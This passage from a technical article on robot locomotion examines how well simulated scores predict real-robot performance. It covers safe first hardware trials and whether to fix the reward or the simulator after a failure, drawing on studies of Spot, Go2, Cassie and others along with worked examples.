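They then calculated the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient, the ordinary Pearson correlation between the policies' simulated scores sᵢ and hardware scores hᵢ:

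SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(hᵢ − h̄) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² Σ(hᵢ − h̄)²)

A bar marks an average over the policies. A value of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

With the simulator settings from a 2019 navigation competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the real robot varied widely. For a score that also rewards short paths, the correlation was 0.60, and 9 of the 36 pairs of policies changed order on the robot.

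When the simulated robot drove into a wall, it slid along the wall instead of stopping. The policies learned to exploit this to cut corners, and the program measured each slide as a straight line, even if that line passed through an obstacle. On the real robot, bump sensors forced a stop on contact.

Kadian and colleagues tested the simulator with sliding on and off, each with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best match came with sliding off and no random error. The correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the path score, and the number of reversed pairs fell to 5. The competition settings also had no random movement error, so the whole improvement came from disabling sliding.

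These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best of 22 combinations using the same nine policies. Nine points also leave a lot of uncertainty. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval around 0.844 runs from about 0.41 to 0.97, and the interval around 0.18 runs from about −0.55 to 0.75.

Disabling sliding made the simulated test more accurate, but the study doesn't show that it produced better policies. The three policies trained with sliding averaged 0.61 on the real path score, compared with 0.55 for the six trained without it. Those six had also trained with random movement errors, so these averages don't isolate the effect of sliding.

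The study shows that one artifact can make simulated scores nearly useless for choosing between policies. However, it concerns navigation and a simulator setting rather than tuned reward weights, and a wheeled robot avoiding cardboard boxes has few of the contact problems of a walking robot.

#### Matching the test to real conditions

*What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations* (Silwal, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) compared five image-processing networks on four tasks with robot hands and arms. Scores from an existing simulated benchmark had a correlation of −0.475 with real results. The correlation rose to 0.895 after the researchers built simulations of the actual tasks, matched the number of training demonstrations, and tested the last saved copy of each policy instead of the best one.

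The correlation is this high partly because some tasks are easier than others. The correlations within individual tasks, calculated from the published success rates, are between 0.66 and 0.79, each based on only five points.

The result is also little evidence about transfer, because the policies on the real robots had trained on real demonstrations. When Silwal and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies on hardware, the success rate at reaching a target fell from 80–97% to zero for all five networks. A simulator can therefore rank design choices well and still produce policies that don't work on the robot.

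Other simulators vary widely in how closely their policy rankings match rankings on real robots. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five policies that control a robot arm from written instructions, using three simulated benchmarks and a real arm. The average correlation between simulated and real rankings was 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70 for the three benchmarks.

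### Comparing weight settings with the correlation

An engineer would apply this method to reward weights by training one policy for each weight setting and testing each policy in simulation and on the robot. In the invented example below, setting A produces the dragging gait and the other four settings produce ordinary gaits.

| Weight setting | Simulated score | Simulated rank | Real score | Real rank |
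|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 1 | 0.10 | 5 |
| B | 0.95 | 2 | 0.85 | 2 |
| C | 0.90 | 3 | 0.88 | 1 |
| D | 0.88 | 4 | 0.84 | 3 |
| E | 0.85 | 5 | 0.80 | 4 |

The correlation is −0.64. Without A it is +0.61, so a single exploit reverses the apparent relation between simulated and real scores.

Suppose the engineer now corrects the simulated friction and A's simulated score drops to 0.30. The correlation rises to 0.99, but almost all of this comes from the gap between A and the other settings. Among B, C, D and E the correlation is still 0.61, and the simulator still ranks B ahead of C. The corrected simulator can be used to reject the exploit, but it is no better for choosing between the sound settings.

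A second measure, the mean maximum rank violation, shows how serious the ranking errors are. As *SimFoundry* (2026) explains, the measure takes the largest real difference between each policy and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences. In the original example, the result is 0.75. After the friction correction, only B and C are in the wrong order, with a real difference of 0.03, and the result falls to 0.012.

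These figures are less reliable when they come from few weight settings. *DREAM* (2026) reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, but from only three policies. If simulated and real scores were unrelated and normally distributed, three policies would still give a correlation of at least 0.98 about 6% of the time, and simulation would rank them correctly one time in six. The uncertainty can still be very large with nine points. Singh tested whether prediction error could rank nine versions of a neural-network simulator and found a rank correlation of 0.23, with an interval from −0.87 to 0.81.

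Each setting also needs enough trials. *RoboWorld* (2026), which tests eight policies in a neural-network simulator, found that the simulator's results correlated better with real results as the number of trials grew. To reliably distinguish a real success rate of 80% from one of 90%, an engineer needs about 200 trials per setting. At six minutes per run, as in the Habitat study, those trials take 20 hours. A laboratory can more easily use the correlation to find a simulator that rejects bad settings than one that identifies the best of several good settings.

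### The first runs on the robot

Calculating the correlation requires hardware runs, and some of the policies may be exploits. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) lists mechanical wear, catastrophic failures and constant supervision among the drawbacks of training on a real robot. A first test is much shorter than training, but one bad fall can still break a leg. It makes sense to test only policies that have passed the simulated checks, starting with the one with the lowest logged forces and vibrations.

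An overhead tether can catch a falling robot, but it should stay slack while the robot is upright. If the tether carries 30% of the robot's weight, the maximum friction under the feet falls by 30%. A gait that drags the feet might work on the tether and fail without it.

The robot can first stand, then step in place, then walk slowly. Liu's remote control limited the B1 to 0.4 m/s and smoothed sudden changes in the commands. Slow tests miss exploits that appear only at high speed, so the engineer should raise the speed gradually and inspect the log after each increase. A policy trained for a single speed, like the Go1 runners, can't be tested this way, so the other precautions matter more.

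Torque limits reduce the damage a bad command can do, but a limit that is too low can make a sound policy fall. One way to choose the limit is to add a small margin to the highest torque in the simulated log, then check in simulation that the policy still walks with that limit. If the real robot keeps reaching the limit, its motors are producing more torque than the simulation predicted, and the run should end.

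The team should agree on the other stop criteria beforehand, such as a maximum tilt, a maximum foot force or a level of joint vibration well above the simulated one. Software has to enforce the criteria that need a fast response, because a person takes roughly a quarter of a second to react, and a policy running at 50 steps a second issues 12 more commands in that time. Kadian and colleagues protected their robot by ending any run that exceeded 40 collisions, and they also had a person watching. When a legged robot is stopped, its joints should resist motion so that the body sinks slowly, because cutting the power would drop it.

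## After a hardware failure, should the weights or the simulator change?

When a hardware test ends in a fall or an automatic stop, an engineer can add or raise a penalty so that the next policy avoids whatever the simulator gets wrong. Alternatively, the engineer can correct the simulator and retrain with the old weights.

In the two-gait example, either change removes the dragging gait. A slip weight above 0.2 makes lifting the feet earn more reward than dragging them. So does correcting the simulated floor to grip a sliding foot as firmly as the real one, even with no slip penalty. But the penalty leaves the floor error in the simulator, so if the engineer later doubles the weight on speed tracking, the threshold for the slip weight doubles to 0.4 and the dragging gait can return. Correcting the floor removes that error, though any others in the simulator remain.

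### Signs that favour each response

The engineer can start by running the failed policy in the simulator with the same speed commands and comparing the two logs. If the bad behaviour appears in both, the simulator reproduced it and the reward penalized it too lightly. If it appears only on hardware, it is better to change the simulator first, because a penalty weight multiplies a quantity that the simulator computes. When that quantity is close to zero, even a large weight changes very little.

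| Failure on the robot | Signs that the simulator should change | Signs that the reward should change |
|---|---|---|
| Feet slip | The same policy barely slips in simulation | The feet also slip in simulation, at little cost |
| Motors are too weak | Measured torque falls short of the command, especially at high joint speeds | Motors deliver the commanded torque but overheat |
| Joints oscillate after a delay | Adding the measured delay to the simulator reproduces the oscillation | The oscillation was already there in simulation |

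With the dragging gait, the feet slide in both the simulation and hardware logs, but only the real floor stops them. Either adding a slip penalty to the reward or correcting the simulator's friction can therefore work.

A penalty on motor torque is a poor substitute for correcting the simulator's torque limit. The penalty for a given torque is the same at any joint speed, but a real motor can deliver less torque at high speeds. Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, fitted a speed-dependent limit for the knees of Spot, a quadruped made by Boston Dynamics. The maximum torque was 97 newton-metres up to about 9.5 radians per second, and the top speed was 25 radians per second. If the limit falls linearly to zero between those speeds, it is about 31 newton-metres at 20 radians per second. A penalty strong enough to keep the policy below 31 newton-metres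 at that speed would also restrict torque at low speeds, where the motor can deliver three times as much.

Delay is usually easy to measure. Miller and colleagues timed how long Spot took to confirm each command and added a 5 ms delay to the simulator. Delay matters more for faster motions. A 20 ms delay is 20% of a cycle for a joint correcting itself ten times a second, but 4% for one correcting itself twice a second. A heavier penalty on abrupt commands can suppress the fast corrections, but the robot then recovers more slowly from a push.

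### Fitting the simulator to the robot's own sensors

Spot provides some of the strongest evidence for correcting the simulator. In early tests, the motors produced less torque than expected, the legs swung too slowly and the joints overshot their targets. Miller and colleagues compared simulated and real runs by how often each value occurred over a whole run. A moment-by-moment comparison would not have worked, because small differences build up until the two robots are at different points in their stride. Their method required only joint positions, joint speeds and the policy's commands, which the robot records without external cameras.

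The Wasserstein distance, one of their two measures, is the smallest average shift that turns one set of values into another. For a single joint, a program can compute it by sorting both sets and pairing the values in order. If a knee takes angles of 10°, 20° and 30° in simulation and 12°, 20° and 34° on the robot, the distance is (2 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2°.

The team recorded four sequences of speed commands on the robot, five times each. A search program then tried about 1,000 combinations of eight simulator parameters, two for joint friction and six for the knees' torque and speed limits. A policy retrained with the combination that best matched the recordings sustained 5.2 m/s on a running track, compared with 3.7 m/s for the baseline policy. It could also run with all four feet off the ground at once, which had previously failed on hardware.

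Miller and colleagues changed the reward weights only slightly when they retrained, so the corrected simulator is the most likely cause of the improvement, though they report no run with unchanged weights. The corrected simulator still left out limits on the robot's power supply, and the legs still swung more slowly on hardware than in simulation.

Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, simplified this method for the Unitree Go2, a successor to the Go1. ("Proprioceptive" means relating to a robot's sensing of its own body.) They measured the Wasserstein distance for each joint separately and averaged the results. Their hardware data came from 64 four-second runs, just over four minutes in total. They fitted small neural networks that add corrections to the simulated joint torques, rather than adjusting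 fixed parameters. They then continued training the policy in the corrected simulator.

This was tested on a Go2 with a spring tied to one back leg, which the original simulator didn't include, and on an unmodified Go2 walking on its hind legs. The table shows how far the robot ended up from its intended position after a four-second command.

| Test | Error before (forward, sideways) | Error after (forward, sideways) |
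|---|---|---|
| Spring, forward at 1 m/s | 2.00 m, 0.48 m | 0.18 m, 0.25 m |
| Spring, sideways at 1 m/s | Failed | 0.11 m, 0.21 m |
| Hind legs, forward at 0.5 m/s | 0.60 m, 0.35 m | 0.00 m, 0.05 m |
| Hind legs, sideways at 0.5 m/s | 1.20 m, 0.50 m | 0.20 m, 0.00 m |
| Hind legs, turning one way | 0.00 m, 0.03 m | 0.25 m, 0.15 m |

Most of the errors shrank considerably, but the one in the last row grew. Dao and Fern measured the positions by hand, to within about 5 cm, and report only one figure per command, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

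Dao and Fern tested corrections between two simulated robots, so they knew exactly what differed. When the difference was joint friction and inertia, adjusting those parameters restored nearly all the lost performance, while the neural networks at best gave no benefit. When the difference was a spring, adjusting friction and inertia produced policies far worse than the original. An engineer therefore needs some idea of what the simulator gets wrong before choosing which correction to fit.

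The method also failed on Digit, Agility Robotics' humanoid. Digit fell whenever it tried to walk backwards, so the recordings contained no backward walking to match, and the corrected simulator didn't reproduce the falls. Adding falls to the data doesn't help much, because a search can match them by making the simulated robot fail in some arbitrary way. The Go1 policy that fell at the start line would have posed the same problem. Changing the reward first may then be the only way to get a policy that stays up long enough to provide useful data.

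Neither team's search adjusted the contact model. If a real floor grips a sliding foot more firmly than the simulated one, a search that adjusts only the joints might increase their friction to imitate the drag. The simulation could then match the logs well even though the simulated foot still slid too easily, and the joints would have too much friction whenever the foot was in the air.

### Measured motors and a company's own account

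In *Booster Lab*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the motors of the Booster T1 humanoid directly. They plotted each motor's torque against its speed, found the point where torque begins to drop, and used it to set both the torque and speed limits in simulation. For the knee, these were 60 newton-metres and 12.57 radians per second. These limits are cautious, since a real motor can still produce some torque beyond that speed. They also calculated the inertia each motor's rotor adds at the joint by multiplying the rotor's own inertia by the square of the gear ratio.

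The real T1 walked at up to 1 m/s and ran at up to 2 m/s, and its hip and knee movements closely resembled those in simulation. But Chen and colleagues didn't train a policy without the measured limits, so it is unknown how much the motor measurements contributed. Everyone on the team is affiliated with Booster Robotics, which makes the T1.

Menlo, the company developing the Asimov humanoid, is more explicit about the limits of reward tuning, writing in *Reward Design* that "reward changes alone did not solve transfer". The walking policy became usable only after the engineers brought the motor model, timing and sensor inputs closer to the hardware. This is a company's report on its own robot, and it gives no success rates or controlled comparison.

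Menlo's *Deep Dive* describes one failure in more detail. Asimov vibrated on start-up, although its motor controllers worked correctly. The engineers traced the vibration to the simulated joints, which had too little damping. A policy trained on those joints had learned to overshoot, and on the robot each overshoot triggered a larger correction. The damping ratio of a joint is

ζ = K_d / (2√(K_p I))

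where K_p is the stiffness, K_d the damping and I the inertia. Below 1, the joint swings past its target before settling. Menlo lists a stiffness of 65 and a damping of 5 for the corrected model. With an assumed inertia of 0.2 kg·m², the ratio is 0.69, and each swing is only about 0.2% as large as the one before. If the damping were 1, the ratio would be 0.14, and each swing would keep about 41% of its size. (Menlo doesn't publish the original damping, so the value of 1 is only an illustration.) A heavier penalty on abrupt commands might have quietened the robot, but the policy would still have learned on joints that responded wrongly.

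### Changing the reward after a hardware test

The two-legged robot Cassie is a clear case for changing the reward. In *Learning Locomotion Skills for Cassie*, Xie, Clary and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to follow a recorded stepping motion. It worked on the robot, but the pelvis shook. According to an earlier version, *Iterative Reinforcement Learning Based Design of Dynamic Locomotion Skills for Cassie* (2019), the pelvis also shook in simulation. The shaking didn't interfere with the simulated task, but it caused excessive wear on hardware. The simulator had predicted the shaking correctly, but the reward didn't penalize it.

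The new reward gave half its weight to a steady pelvis and half to following the intended position or speed:

r = 0.5 exp(−‖ω‖²) + 0.5 r_track

where ω is the pelvis's angular velocity. When the team simply continued training on this reward with a target speed of zero, the robot learned to stand still, which keeps the pelvis very steady. They therefore added a penalty for departing from the old policy:

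J = J_reward − w J_difference

J_difference is the average squared difference between the new and old policies' commands in a stored set of situations, and w was 10. The next policy stepped with a much steadier pelvis in simulation and on the robot.

The team used the same procedure for other improvements. A reward for low vertical foot speed softened impacts that could have damaged the legs, and a reward for low joint acceleration made landings quieter. Another change made the robot lift its feet to 20 cm instead of 10 cm. All of these changes added new reward terms rather than reweighting old ones, and none of the faults they fixed came from exploiting a physics error.

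The Cassie project also depended on an accurate simulator. Setting the motors' added inertia to zero made learning impossible. Policies trained on the robot's exact position and speed failed on hardware, but policies trained on the robot's own estimates of these values worked. Xie and colleagues did not randomize the physics.

Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026) put human shoes on a Go2 and continued training on the robot itself. *SHOES*, their paper, publishes the weights from before and after deployment.

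| Reward term | Weight in simulation | Weight on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking linear velocity | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Tracking turning rate | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Foot slip | −0.25 | 0 |
| Change of command | −0.05 | 0 |
| Soft landing | −0.001 | 0 |
| Ten other terms | Various | 0 |

When the researchers kept the other terms during this second stage, the policy tended to stand still or walk too cautiously. Dropping them was less risky because most of the original network stayed fixed and training adjusted only a small added part. With the new reward weights, the robot trained for 30,000 steps, or ten minutes of walking, without emergency intervention. When told to walk backwards at 0.30 m/s in shoes, it reached 0.10 m/s before this training and 0.25 m/s afterwards. The original policy reached 0.15 m/s without shoes.

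The table leaves out a change to the tracking reward that may have mattered as much as the weights. The original reward gave a robot moving at 0.10 m/s instead of 0.30 m/s about 85% of full credit, while the new one gives it less than 1%. The hardware comparison covers only one speed command, and the improvement came from both the new reward and training on real physics.

A robot learning on a real floor can't exploit simulated friction, so it no longer needs a slip penalty to prevent that. Penalties that protect the motors are harder to remove. In simulated tests with other footwear, the measured penalty for abrupt commands rose from 0.725 to 0.790 after the second stage.

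### Using hardware trials to choose the physics ranges

Engineers can also feed hardware results back into training automatically. Ma and colleagues tested two methods that choose randomization ranges this way, keeping the Go1's reward fixed. The cross-entropy method samples several sets of ranges, trains a policy on each, tests the policies on the robot, and then samples new sets closer to the best ones. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the hardware results and uses it to pick the next set.

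| How the ranges were chosen | Speed on the robot (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method, within the physics prior | 1.46 ± 0.12 | 5.00 |
| Bayesian optimization, within the physics prior | 1.28 ± 0.62 | 4.00 |
| Cross-entropy method, from the simulator's defaults | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4's ranges, average of 16 sets | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 |

Without the physics prior (the limits within which an earlier policy still worked in simulation), the cross-entropy method never produced a policy that could walk on the robot. Hardware feedback is of little use if every policy fails, which was also the problem with Digit.

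The gap between 1.46 and 1.28 m/s is much smaller than the variation in the Bayesian results, so the comparison doesn't show which feedback method is better. Neither matched the average speed from GPT-4's ranges, which used no hardware feedback, but the cross-entropy policies covered the full 5 metres, slightly more than the 4.64-metre average for GPT-4's ranges. Cross-entropy took 10 hours and Bayesian optimization took 20, compared with 3 for GPT-4's ranges. The feedback methods have to wait for each round of robot tests before starting the next, and the policies they test along the way may be unsafe.

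An engineer could use the same methods to choose reward weights. But tuning only for a high hardware score doesn't identify what was wrong with the simulator, and it may fit the settings to one floor or one battery charge.

### What a few successful trials can prove

Suppose a policy succeeds with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that every trial succeeds is pⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the lowest success rate that n perfect trials leave open at one-sided 95% confidence:

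p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Successes, with no failures | Lowest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong's 60 kg quadruped learned to walk on hardware while their method adjusted the reward weights. It completed all five trials without falling and reached 0.3 m/s after about 40 minutes, matching the simulation. This is impressive for such a heavy robot, but five trials are limited evidence of reliability, since a method with a 55% success rate would succeed in all five about 5% of the time.

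Tuning makes the problem worse because the engineer reports the setting that did best. If eight weight settings each have a true success rate of 60%, the chance that a particular one succeeds five times in five is about 8%, but the chance that at least one of the eight does is 48%. The 55% limit therefore doesn't apply to a setting picked as the best of several. The engineer should run new trials on the chosen setting, ideally on more than one floor, and exclude the trials used to choose it.

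### A robot whose feet slide only on hardware

In an invented example, a 15 kg quadruped trots cleanly in simulation, but on the lab floor its feet slide about 5 cm per step and it veers to one side.

The engineer should first check that the simulated feet stay still on the ground, by calculating their movement from their positions instead of relying on the simulator's contact signal. If the feet slide, the slip penalty isn't registering it, and the engineer should fix how it measures slip. Suppose instead that the feet barely move, averaging 0.002 m/s while on the ground. A slip weight of −1 then gives a penalty of 0.002 per time step, and a weight of −10 gives 0.02. If good speed tracking earns 5, neither penalty is likely to change the gait much during training.

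Next, the engineer compares the friction the gait needs with the friction the floor provides. In the simulated log, the sideways force on a foot peaks at 0.6 times the downward force, and the simulated floor has a friction coefficient of 0.8. The engineer then locks the real robot's joints and pulls it across the floor with a spring scale. It starts to slide at 66 newtons. The robot weighs 147 newtons, so the real coefficient is about 0.45, which is less than the 0.6 the gait needs.

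To check this explanation, the engineer runs the old policy in the simulator with a friction coefficient of 0.45. If the feet slide about 5 cm and the robot veers, the simulator should change. The engineer can then retrain with the old reward weights and friction coefficients from 0.35 to 0.8. A range is safer than the single measured value because, in Acosta and colleagues' tests, each simulator needed a different friction coefficient to match the same real motion. The feet will now slip during training, so the existing slip penalty can influence the gait.

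If the simulated feet still don't slide, the cause is something else, perhaps the motors or the timing. At a walking speed of 1 m/s, the body moves 2 cm during a 20 ms delay, so a late foot may touch down while it is still swinging forward. The engineer should be able to see this in the joint logs and can then correct the delay or the motor model.

A reward change makes sense if the robot also has to work on floors that nobody can measure beforehand. The engineer could penalize the ratio of sideways to downward force whenever it exceeds 0.35. This penalty would have an effect even in the original simulation, where the ratio is already high but slip is low. However, it would limit the robot's acceleration and braking to about 3.4 m/s² on level ground.

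If the engineer changes both the friction and the reward, they can separate the effects by training with the old and new rewards at both the old and new friction values. This takes four runs, or about half a day at three hours each. On the robot, measuring slip distance is more informative at first than counting falls, because every step provides a measurement. A drop from 5 cm to 5 mm should be obvious within a run or two, while showing that the robot stays upright in at least 90% of runs takes 29 runs without a fall.
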